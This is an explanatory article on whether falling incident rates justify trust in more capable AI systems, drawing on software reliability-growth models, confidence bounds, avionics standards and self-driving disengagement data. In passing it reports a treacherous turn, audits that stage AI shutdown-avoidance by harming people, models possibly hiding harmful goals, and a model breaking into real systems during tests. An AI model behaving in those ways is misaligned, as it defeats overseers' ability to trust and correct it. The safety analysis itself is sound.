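# When Declining Incident Rates Justify Trust in Increasingly Capable AI Systems

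## What is the argument from falling incidents to trust?

The incident rate of a system is the number of times it caused harm, or did something its operators had ruled out, divided by the amount of use it got. Engineers track this rate because they can seldom confirm that a complicated system is safe by inspecting it. Instead, they run it, record what goes wrong, fix what they can, and check whether problems become rarer. Software engineers in telephony, aviation and nuclear power have worked this way for decades. People now reason similarly about artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that models misbehave less often than they used to, so users can rely on them more. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted". A falling incident rate is evidence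 of something, but it is hard to say whether it justifies trust, and people draw quite different conclusions from it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom told a story in which people reach such a conclusion. AI systems gradually take over trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. This mostly goes well, but occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the software's errors of judgment, and some people call for smarter software. Smarter cars then crash less, and robots that aim better kill fewer bystanders. The public concludes, "The smarter the AI, the safer it is." Later, researchers test a much more general machine intelligence in a closed environment. It behaves better as they make it smarter, so they let it out, and disaster follows. Bostrom explains that a system may behave well only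 while it is weak, a possibility he calls the treacherous turn.

The people in the story read the data correctly. The cars do crash less, and anyone who still objects has to explain why so many earlier warnings were wrong. But the recorded accidents all came from poor judgment, which greater intelligence does much to correct. The researchers can therefore learn very little from them about a system that judges well but pursues the wrong goal.

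### The argument and its three claims

Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. As AI systems became more capable, their incident rate fell.
2. The rate fell because the systems got better, and not because people used them differently or recorded fewer of their failures.
3. The rate is now low enough, given the harm that an incident can do.
4. The next, more capable system will fail in the same ways as the present one, no more often and with no worse results.
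5. Therefore the next system will be safe.

In conversation, people tend to jump from the first line to the last, but the argument can stop at an earlier conclusion. Lines 1 and 2 support only the claim that this system has improved (the improvement claim). Lines 1 to 3 support the claim that this system is safe enough (the adequacy claim). All four lines are needed to support the claim that the next system will be safe (the successor claim).

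The improvement claim compares two rates. It requires only some assurance that they measure the same thing, not a view about how much risk is tolerable.

The adequacy claim needs a threshold, and the threshold has to come from outside the incident record. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, gives the example of the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England in an emergency. The original requirement was fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands. People doubted that anyone could demonstrate this, so analysts went back to the safety case for the whole reactor and found that one in 1,000 would be enough. The change had nothing to do with how often the software failed. For flight-critical electronics in civil aircraft, Littlewood cites a threshold of one failure in a billion hours. The trend in incidents doesn't show whether a system meets its threshold,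 because a rate that has halved every year for a decade may still be far too high, and a flat rate may have been low enough all along.

The successor claim concerns a system that has no record yet. Littlewood thought that people's trust in computers had mostly turned out well, and that catastrophes from software faults were surprisingly rare. He still called it rash to assume that future systems would deserve the same trust, because their complexity and society's dependence on them kept growing. Someone might concede that the current system doesn't meet the threshold for trust but predict, by extrapolating the decline in incidents, that its successor will. That forecast still requires a threshold, and it depends even more on line 4.

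### Which claim do people make about current AI?

Much of the disagreement about current models is about how far along this list their record reaches. Jan Leike, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend), described the recent trend in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). His main measure is an automated audit. One AI model tries to draw out bad behavior from another by placing it in a scenario, such as a looming shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and a third model then judges the transcript. On this audit, the Claude model that Anthropic released in September 2025 did much better than those from May, and the one from November did better again. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, though the best available. It also covers behavior in staged tests, not incidents in ordinary use, so even the improvement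 claim depends on how well the tests resemble real work.

Leike accepts that claim but not the successor claim. He writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what the models produce. Once models act in ways that people cannot follow, many of the current methods will no longer work as they do now.

Others think the improvement is not enough. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), agrees that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but thinks the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), is much less satisfied. He thinks companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks that society accepts from, say, nuclear reactors. This could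 be true even if every favorable trend is real.

Some researchers have revised their forecasts because of the record. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. He finds current models better aligned than he had expected. His new estimate is a large move toward the successor claim, but the adequacy claim still looks weak, since hardly anyone would accept a 5% chance of extinction from any other technology.

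One developer, Anthropic, makes a version of the successor claim in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks earlier Claude models lacked the skill to hide harmful goals reliably across a huge volume of use, so if they had been steadily pursuing such goals, warning signs should have turned up after release. None did, and Anthropic concludes that its way of building models probably tends to produce models without such goals, at least when the new model broadly resembles the old ones. Because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than previous releases, Anthropic gave the argument less weight than before. That seems right, since the argument has some force but is weakest where the new system differs most from earlier ones.

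The same document calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model the company had released but rates its overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic reconciles these judgments by comparing the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who makes fewer mistakes per climb than a careless novice but may put clients in more danger by leading harder climbs (quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). The trend across models has not been perfectly steady either. In a later automated audit, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, though better than Mythos 5.

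### Incidents, exposure and rates

All of these claims rest on a fraction, and both halves of it take some care.

The top half of an incident rate is the number of incidents. An incident is narrower than a failure, which Avižienis and colleagues define as any departure from correct service. A chatbot that gets a date wrong has failed without causing an incident, whereas an agent (an AI model that acts through tools over many steps) that deletes a customer's files without permission has caused one. Whoever counts incidents must also decide where one ends and another begins. In 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One of these consisted of four separate runs against the same target, so the same events can be counted as four incidents or seven runs.

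The denominator of an incident rate is exposure, the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred. It may be measured in hours, miles, tasks or tool calls. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, measured it by the time a program spends running, because "software that is never executed never fails."

Suppose a company's AI agent causes 40 incidents over 1 million tasks in its first year and 60 incidents over 6 million tasks in its second. The count has risen by 50%, but the rate has fallen from 40 per million tasks to 10, so the agent is now a quarter as likely to cause an incident on any given task. The count matters to a regulator who worries about total harm, while a customer deciding whether to give the agent one more task should care about the rate.

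Exposure is easy to inflate. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of roughly 21 incidents per million transcripts. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and ended up with four incidents in total, or less than one per hundred million. The second rate is more than two thousand times lower, although the models are no safer. Many of the extra transcripts offered no opportunity for this kind of incident, so they should not count as exposure. The narrow scan understated exposure because it left out some transcripts in which the model did have internet access, and it therefore missed the fourth incident.

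The fraction does not account for severity, meaning how much harm an incident does. If the average incident in the agent's second year did four times as much damage as in the first, the expected damage per task would not have changed, and total damage would have grown sixfold. Engineers therefore sort failures into severity classes and set a separate limit for each. Avižienis and colleagues define the most severe class as catastrophic failures, whose harm exceeds the benefit of the service by orders of magnitude or is too great to compare with it.

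A fault is a defect that causes a failure only under certain conditions, so it can remain in a system for years without causing trouble. A failure mode is a distinct way of failing, such as deleting the wrong files or sending confidential data to a stranger. An overall incident rate combines all failure modes, so it can fall because a common, minor one has disappeared while a rare, serious one is as likely as ever.

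The last term is the operational profile, the mix of inputs and situations that a system encounters in use, and how often each occurs. A change in this profile can lower the incident rate even if the system has not improved. In the example above, suppose the first year's million tasks were all repairs to large programs. In the second year, customers brought another million repairs, which again produced 40 incidents, and 5 million requests to tidy up short documents, which produced 20. The total is 60 incidents in 6 million tasks, so the overall rate has fallen by three quarters, but the rate on program repairs is still 40 per million. The overall rate fell because customers gave the agent easier work, not because the agent improved, so line 2 of the argument is false.

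### Why software fails at random

Software doesn't wear out like a brake pad, whose age and thickness let a mechanic estimate when it will fail. Littlewood describes software as pure design, with no physical source of failure, so every software failure comes from a mistake that was already there. In a trained AI model, the mistake may lie in what training produced rather than in a line of code someone typed, but aging still doesn't cause it.

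If a program fails on a certain input, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that it still makes sense to talk about the probability and rate of failure, because the fault is deterministic but the arrival of the inputs that trigger it is not. For example, a payroll program that miscalculates only for 29 February always gets that date wrong, but how often it fails depends on how often someone enters the date. Its owners don't know which inputs trigger failures or when the next one will come, so failures appear random to them.

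Language models also add randomness, because they normally choose each word partly by chance, so the same request can end well one time and badly the next. In one of the incidents at Anthropic, the model identified its target as real and stopped its attack. When researchers re-ran it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the re-runs, so the good outcome in the log had been partly luck.

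A failure rate therefore describes a program in a particular setting, and Littlewood notes that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. If neither the program nor its operational profile changes, the expected rate stays constant over time, which is how Musa and Ackerman model software that nobody is repairing. When the observed rate falls, either someone removed faults, the use shifted toward inputs that the program handles well, failures went unrecorded, or the period was a lucky one. Reliability-growth models, which are statistical tools for forecasting from a failure log, assume that the rate fell because faults were removed.

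## How do reliability-growth models turn a failure log into a forecast?

A failure log lists the times at which a system failed, measured in hours of operation or some other unit of exposure. While engineers are still repairing the system, the average failure rate over the whole log is out of date, because it includes failures from faults they have since removed. A reliability-growth model instead estimates the failure intensity, which is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure at a given moment. The analyst assumes a formula for how the intensity falls, fits it to the log, and calculates the intensity at the end of the test. The analyst then extends the fitted curve past that point to forecast later failures.

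### Duane's line and Crow's power law

In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane studied test records for aircraft equipment such as generators, hydromechanical devices and jet engines. At each point in a test, he divided the failures so far by the test hours so far. He plotted this cumulative rate against the hours, with both axes on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell roughly along a straight line sloping down. Such a line means each tenfold increase in test time cuts the cumulative rate by the same factor.

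Duane proposed a slope of 0.5 (ignoring the minus sign) for every system, so that ten times the testing would cut the cumulative rate by a factor of about three. But the US Department of Defense's handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), better known as MIL-HDBK-189C, gives slopes from 0.23 to 0.53, averaging 0.34, for past systems whose use was measured in time or distance. At that average, ten times the testing cuts the cumulative rate by only a little more than half.

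Duane's line amounts to a formula for N(t), the expected number of failures by time t:

N(t) = λt^β

Here λ sets the overall scale, and β is one minus Duane's slope. When β equals 1, failures accumulate in proportion to time, so the system is neither improving nor getting worse. When β is less than 1, they accumulate more and more slowly. The failure intensity, the rate at which N(t) is rising, is λβt^(β−1). This equals β times the average failure rate so far, so a system with a β of 0.5 now fails at half its average rate to date.

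Duane made no allowance for chance. In the 1970s Larry Crow, who worked on reliability for the US Army, turned the line into a statistical model by treating the failures as a Poisson process, in which failures arrive at random, the numbers in separate stretches of time are independent, and the intensity at each moment determines how many to expect. This let analysts put error margins on their estimates and test whether the formula fitted the data.

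The actual intensity stays level while engineers leave the design alone and drops when they install a fix that works. Crow's curve falls smoothly instead, so the modeled system becomes more reliable even during hours when nobody changes it. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of US military practice, counts this as a theoretical problem with the model, which has become the industry standard. The formula also gives an infinite intensity at the start of a test. Neither flaw matters much in the middle of a long test with many small fixes.

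### Six failures in 1,000 hours

Suppose engineers test a system for 1,000 hours, fixing each fault as it appears, and the system fails at 10, 30, 80, 190, 420 and 850 hours. The gaps are getting longer, which suggests improvement. To measure it, Crow's method takes the n failure times t₁, t₂ and so on, in a test of length T, and estimates

β = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

The logarithm ln(T/tᵢ) is large for a failure early in the test and close to zero for one near the end. If the intensity were constant, these logarithms would average about 1, and β would be near 1. Here they are 4.61, 3.51, 2.53, 1.66, 0.87 and 0.16, which add up to 13.3. Dividing the number of failures, six, by this sum gives a β of about 0.45.

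The average rate is six failures in 1,000 hours, or one every 167 hours. The current intensity is 0.45 times that, about 0.0027 per hour, or one failure every 370 hours. A buyer who relied on the average would think the system less than half as reliable as the model implies.

The forecast depends on what the engineers do next. If they freeze the design, the intensity stays at 0.0027 and they should expect 2.7 failures in the next 1,000 hours. If they keep fixing faults as before, they should expect about 2.2. Each halving of the intensity takes more testing than the last, though. With a β of 0.45, it requires about three and a half times as much total testing, so the system would need roughly 6,100 hours in all to reach one failure per 1,000 hours.

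Six failures is a small sample. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, recommends replacing n with n − 1 in the formula for β, because the ordinary version tends to overestimate β in small samples. That correction raises the estimated time between failures to 444 hours, with an 80% confidence interval from 177 hours, barely above the plain average, to 933 hours.

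The evidence of improvement is stronger. If the intensity had been constant, six failures would fall this early in fewer than one test in a hundred. The log therefore supports the improvement claim fairly well but leaves the adequacy claim very uncertain, unless the threshold is very lenient. More failures would narrow the range. In a Department of Defense example, 45 failures in 300 hours yield an estimate of one failure every 8.1 hours, with a 90% interval from 5.7 to 11.9 hours, though few people would want to rely on a system that fails that often.

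### What the models assume about faults and repairs

Crow's formula describes only the failure log, but software engineers also built models that start from the faults inside the system. Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first in 1972. According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002), it assumes that a program begins with a fixed number of faults, each equally likely to cause a failure. It also assumes that programmers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure and add no new ones. If a program had ten faults, each causing an average of one failure per 1,000 hours, it would start at ten failures per 1,000 hours, and each repair would lower that rate by one.

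Goel and Okumoto kept the assumption of instant, perfect repairs but treated the total number of failures as uncertain. In their model, the expected number of failures by time t is F(1 − e^(−φt)), where F is the expected total over an unlimited test and φ is the rate at which each remaining fault causes failures. The failure intensity falls exponentially, and the expected count levels off at F. Under the power law with β between 0 and 1, the expected count grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit.

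Fitting Goel and Okumoto's formula to the same six failures gives an expected total of 6.2, which would mean the engineers had found nearly everything. The formula puts the current intensity at one failure in about 1,350 hours and predicts 0.2 failures in the next 1,000 hours of testing and fixing. The power law puts the intensity at one failure in 370 hours and predicts 2.2 failures. The tenfold difference between the predicted counts comes entirely from what each model assumes about the failures still to come.

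The assumption that all faults contribute equally to unreliability is hard to defend. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) points out that their contributions vary enormously. Testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first. The University of St Andrews' *Reliability growth models* explains that later repairs then bring smaller gains because the remaining faults seldom cause failures. An analyst who treats all faults as equal will expect later repairs to help as much as early ones, and will tend to be too optimistic.

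In Littlewood and Verrall's 1973 model, the effect of each repair is random. The failure intensity tends to fall, by smaller amounts as time goes on, but any single repair may raise it by introducing a new fault. The analyst starts from a prior, an explicit view of the program based on, say, an earlier version or expert opinion, and updates it with each new gap between failures. The analyst can therefore make a forecast from very few failures, but that forecast depends heavily on the prior.

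None of these formulas includes the operational profile, the mix of inputs a system receives in real use. Anyone who uses them to predict performance in service from test data assumes that the tests present the same mix, and that the mix stays constant while the log accumulates. The National Research Council gives the example of engineers who test a system in the cold, fix what fails, and then test it in the heat. The failure rate may rise even though the system has fewer faults. If they tested in the heat first, the failure rate could fall even if the system had not improved.

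### Checking a forecast against later failures

An analyst can check a model by fitting it to the first part of a log and comparing its forecast with the rest. In the example above, five failures had occurred by 500 hours. When fitted to those five, the power law forecasts 2.1 more failures by 1,000 hours, and Goel and Okumoto's formula forecasts 0.3. One more occurred, which is compatible with both forecasts, so the check doesn't help the analyst choose between the models for the next 1,000 hours.

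With a longer log, the analyst can refit the model after every failure and forecast when the next one will come. If the forecasts are sound, about half the failures will arrive before the median forecast time, about a tenth before the 10th percentile, and so on. If failures keep arriving sooner than forecast, the model is too optimistic for this system, and the analyst can correct for the bias or try another model. Because the forecasts can be checked this way, the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance which model's assumptions are true.

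Littlewood and Strigini call growth modeling probably one of the most successful techniques for assessing software. Given suitable data, they write, analysts can generally obtain accurate estimates and know that they are accurate. But they add that the models are in effect "sophisticated techniques for trend fitting", which don't capture short-term reversals. If the last fix before release introduced a serious fault, the log contains no failures from it yet, and the fitted failure rate still falls. The UK nuclear industry therefore treats any changed program as a new one that has to demonstrate its reliability from scratch.

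A curve can also pass a statistical test of fit despite a large mismatch with the data. In one example from the Department of Defense, an aircraft had 13 failures in its first 20 flight hours, 16 in the next 20, and then 5, 8 and 7 in the next three periods. The fitted power law predicted about 10 for the second period. It still passed, because chance alone would produce a mismatch this large about one time in seven. Passing such a test is weak support for the curve, especially for extending it well beyond the data.

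### Planned growth in military purchasing

The US military uses growth models both to plan development and to judge its results. Before testing begins, the program manager and the contractor draw a planned growth curve, which shows how reliable the system should be after each stretch of testing. In an example from the Department of Defense, the buyer wants an average of at least 100 hours between failures. The system is expected to average 68 hours between failures over the first 500 hours of testing, and the schedule allows 2,800 hours of testing in total. The planners aim for an average of 130 hours by the end because the contractor must demonstrate 100 hours with 80% confidence, and a system that truly averaged 100 would have at most a one-in-five chance of doing so.

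The curve assumes that engineers fix the faults they find. In a pure test-fix-test program, they stop at each failure, fix the fault and resume with a slightly better system. Few programs can stop every time, so engineers often install fixes while testing continues or save them for a break between test phases. Saved-up fixes produce a sudden jump in reliability that Crow's smooth curve doesn't fit. They are also somewhat less effective on average, because engineers have less chance to discover that a fix failed or caused a new problem.

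As testing goes on, managers compare the estimates with the plan. In another of the handbook's examples, the target is 70 hours between failures after 1,875 hours of testing, so the planned figure at 1,000 hours of testing is about 60 hours. Analysts simulate 2,500 failure logs for a system that is exactly on plan, and a fifth of the logs give an estimate of about 46 hours or less at that point. If the real estimate is that low, managers treat it as a warning and may put more effort into fixes or change a supplier.

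Planners can also estimate the limit on improvement. Engineers leave some failure modes alone, such as those in off-the-shelf parts, and a fix seldom eliminates the failure mode it targets. In past programs, the average fix removed about 70% of that mode's failure rate. If engineers eventually apply fixes this effective to failure modes responsible for 95% of the initial failure rate, about a third of the initial rate will remain, so the average time between failures can roughly triple at most. The power law has no such limit, so extending it far enough will produce a forecast of any reliability, however high.

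The Department of Defense accepts extrapolation only while the test conditions and engineering effort stay the same. If a new test environment introduces new failure modes, planners may start a new curve. Too many systems have missed their reliability thresholds in the operational test that follows development, which the handbook attributes to initial reliability that was too low. An older military standard had encouraged starting low. According to the National Research Council, critics objected that the standard expected about 70% of a system's reliability to come from growth during testing and only 30% from design.

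### Why avionics guidance gives the models no credit

Civil aviation is much stricter about software. DO-178C, the guidance regulators use to assess aircraft software, concentrates on how developers specify, build and verify it, with tougher requirements where a failure would do more harm. Meeting those requirements doesn't give engineers a software failure rate to use alongside hardware rates in safety calculations. The guidance also offers no way to use software reliability models. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Other industries are more receptive to statistical evidence. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing and describes how a failure-free history could count in favor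 of existing software.

Daniels and Tudor agree with the aviation guidance. They object that the statistics usually treat each run of a program as having the same chance of success, although programs carry information over from one run to the next. Their example is a program with a counter that can go no higher than 65,535. It works 65,535 times, which builds confidence in it, and fails on the next run. This is a good reason to distrust short tests, but a weaker objection to probability itself, since a test with runs as long as those in service would reveal the fault.

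The refusal in DO-178C is compatible with Littlewood and Strigini's praise for the models. They thought the models adequate for the reliability that many practical systems need, but flight-critical software needs failure rates too low for any feasible test to demonstrate. A bad final repair also matters far more when one failure can bring down an airliner. A growth model may be well suited to a prototype that fails every few days.

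### Self-driving cars in California

California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report their mileage and every disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode. These reports are one of the few public failure logs for an AI system that also include exposure, in this case miles driven. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) reanalyzed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. They assumed that each company's disengagements per mile changed by a constant percentage each month, and estimated that percentage from the monthly counts and mileage.

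| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved by this measure. A 7% monthly decline would have cut Cruise's rate by about four fifths over the two years. Zoox shows no trend, but it had driven too little to conclude much from that.

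Whether Waymo appears to be improving depends on how much random variation the analyst allows for. In a Poisson process, the variance of a monthly count equals its expected value, so if an analyst expects 16 disengagements in a month, the actual count will typically differ by about four. Waymo's counts had about twice that variance. Some months may have had clusters of related events, or the company may have changed its mix of cars and routes. Waymo appeared to be improving slightly when Pan and colleagues ignored the extra variation, but allowing for it increased the margin of error by about 40%, and they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero. They advise continuing to monitor and not reporting progress.

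Waymo had the most disengagements in total but the lowest rate of the four companies, at one per 12,000 miles compared with one per 1,700 for Zoox. Its flat trend therefore doesn't prove that its cars were worse. Comparing rates between companies is also risky, because they may have driven on different roads and given their test drivers different instructions.

A more basic problem is that disengagements depend on the driver. A cautious driver may take over when the car would have managed safely, adding an event to the log although nothing dangerous happened, while an inattentive driver may miss a real hazard and add no event. A company could therefore lower its disengagement rate by telling drivers to intervene less, which might make its cars more dangerous. Crashes are much rarer and more severe than disengagements, and they may come from different failure modes. Pan and colleagues warn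 against pooling the two unless the analyst explicitly models severity.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since reached a similar view. In 2026 it dropped its disengagement reports, which had included precautionary and routine takeovers. The DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under the revised rules, a test driver's takeover counts only when it responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. This should remove much noise from cautious drivers, but hazards that drivers never notice will still go unrecorded.

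Pan and colleagues want to apply the same methods to AI agents by counting events such as unsafe tool calls against hours of work and treating retraining and tighter permissions as the repairs. They found no long-running field record with the necessary exposure data. Retraining also probably doesn't resemble the perfect repairs that the simpler models assume. In a laboratory study they summarize, researchers retrained an image classifier as they attacked it with distorted pictures, and its accuracy could fall before it recovered. This pattern looks much more like the uncertain repairs in Littlewood and Verrall's model.

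## How much operation does it take to show that a system is safe enough?

A growth model gives a best estimate of the current failure rate, but the adequacy claim also requires knowing how high the rate could still be, given the record so far. Someone deciding whether to license a driverless car, for example, needs that upper limit. Statisticians provide it with a confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the observations at a stated level of confidence. The simplest and most favorable case is a test with no failures.

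### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and failures arrive independently of one another. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). If λt is large, a clean run would take remarkable luck, and analysts usually rule out any rate that gives a clean run less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

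λt = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

After t hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/t, so showing that the rate is below λ takes 3/λ failure-free hours. Showing a rate below one failure in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 failure-free hours, or about four months of continuous running. For one failure in a billion hours, the threshold for flight-critical electronics, it takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

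*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that this system has a 95% chance of being better than the bound. That chance also depends on how likely it seemed before the test that the system was good.

Any failure during the test increases the amount of operation needed. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure and 7.8 after three. In Anthropic's first scan, the rate was 21 incidents per million transcripts, but it was based on only three incidents, so its 95% upper bound is 55 per million, even if every transcript counts as an independent trial.

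If 100,000 copies of a system run at once, they accumulate 3 billion hours of operation in under three and a half years. AI models can build up a record faster than aircraft computers, since a popular chatbot can handle 3 billion requests within days. But only failures that someone notices enter the formula, so the company would have to check those requests well enough to catch a single serious incident among a billion.

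### One failure in a billion hours

The avionics threshold is strict because even a very low failure rate adds up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a rate of one failure in a billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many systems that could fail this badly.

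In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system at this level, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With ten copies, about as many as budgets allowed, the wait would be 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would be 114 years. A single failure is too little data for a good estimate, so a serious test would take even longer.

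Butler and Finelli then asked whether a reliability-growth model could shorten the wait. They used data from an experiment in which the chance that a program failed on a given input had dropped from 98% to less than 0.1% over six rounds of bug removal. The points lay roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Butler and Finelli extended the line. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than three inputs in a quadrillion (10^15). If the trend continued, programmers would reach that rate by removing 23 bugs, but the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Assuming that the trend continues so far beyond any data is generous to the model.

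Engineers had also hoped to reach such rates by combining less reliable programs. Suppose three teams separately write the same program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. When the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would imply. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to observe the combined system for as long as they would a single program. A developer who relies on one AI model to catch another's mistakes would face the same problem, unless there is evidence that the two rarely fail together.

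Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about testing. They also thought that good development practice, mathematical proof and experience with similar products were not enough, even combined. They suggested designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't need to be ultra-reliable. UK nuclear guidelines, for example, did not allow anyone to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants had to have separate backups.

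Both papers concern how much safety people can demonstrate, but a system may be much safer than that. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, supposes that each critical avionics system fails catastrophically once every 10,000 hours, roughly the best rate that realistic testing can establish. With 100 such systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, the world would have 500,000 fatal accidents annually. There were actually about 40 airliner accidents a year, from all causes. Avionics engineers had evidently built far safer systems than they could prove in advance, but nobody could be sure of that until the aircraft had flown for many years.

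Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say their 1993 work set no fixed limit on what testing can establish, although people often cite it for one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical, and faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. As tests grow longer, chance matters less, and more of the remaining doubt is about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the results can be trusted.

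### Why the last faults take so long to find

Reliability becomes hard to demonstrate well before the target is as strict as one failure in a billion hours. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini tracked a command-and-control system through 130 failures. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

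The power-law curve fitted earlier to six failures behaves in the same way. It had a β of 0.45 and an intensity of 0.0027 failures per hour after 1,000 hours. Reducing the intensity to one failure in a million hours means cutting it by a factor of 2,700. Because the intensity falls in proportion to t^(−0.55), that multiplies the testing time by 2,700^(1/0.55), or about 1.7 million, so the engineers would need some 1.7 billion hours. They would spend nearly all of that time waiting for faults to appear, because if the system were already that reliable, they could demonstrate it at 95% confidence with 3 million failure-free hours.

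In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published data on some large software systems in which, by Littlewood and Strigini's account, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A thousand such faults would together produce one failure every five years, and removing one would reduce the failure rate by 0.1%. Adams's data also suggested that some systems eventually stop improving, because a fix becomes as likely to introduce a serious fault as to remove one.

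These rare faults can do only limited damage to the overall rate, however, and in 1996 Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield used this to derive a worst-case bound. Take one fault that causes failures at a rate of r per hour, and suppose programmers remove it the first time it does so. The probability that the fault is still there after t hours is e^(−rt), so its expected contribution to the failure intensity at that point is

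r × e^(−rt)

If r is high, the fault has almost certainly shown itself and gone. If r is very low, the fault is probably still there but hardly matters. The contribution is greatest for a fault in between, with r equal to 1/t, and it is then 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure intensity of at most

N/(et)

This holds whatever the rates of the individual faults. If the system in the earlier example started with 20 faults, its expected intensity is at most 0.0074 per hour after 1,000 hours and at most one in a million per hour after 7.4 million hours. That is still a very long test, but the test under the power law had to be more than 200 times as long, because that model assumes an unlimited number of rare faults.

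The bound depends on strong assumptions. It needs a credible upper limit on N, the number of faults. Programmers must remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, without adding another. Each fault's failure rate must also stay the same, so the operational profile can't change. The bound is an average over the ways a test might have gone, so an unlucky program may be worse. For a trained AI model, it isn't clear what to count as one fault.

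In his 2013 paper Bishop applied similar reasoning to the whole life of a fleet. If engineers have a probability p of finding and fixing a fault after each failure, the fault will cause 1/p failures on average before they remove it, provided the fleet stays on the ground during each attempted fix. In his example, an avionics program has one dangerous fault, engineers have a 10% chance of fixing it after each failure, and one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident. The fleet would then have on average ten failures and 0.01 accidents over its lifetime, regardless of the fault's failure rate. If the aircraft keep flying during fixes that take three months, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles to 0.021. Over 16 million hours of operation, that is close to one accident per billion hours, about 80 times lower than the rate without any fixes.

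Regulators don't accept this argument as grounds for approval, partly because it places more of the risk on the people who fly first. The argument also depends on most failures being survivable, because a single catastrophic failure may leave engineers no chance to fix the fault.

### What the assessor believes beforehand

A test result justifies more confidence in a system when there was already good reason to trust it. Bayesian statistics represents this earlier trust with a prior, which here gives a weight to each possible failure rate.

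Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer with almost no prior knowledge, who treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ clean hours, this observer gives a rate of λ a weight of t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over these weights gives

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without an accident, the observer should expect an even chance of another 1,000, a 91% chance of another 100, and a 9% chance of another 10,000. A year without an accident is therefore quite good evidence that the next month will be accident-free, but poor evidence that the next decade will be.

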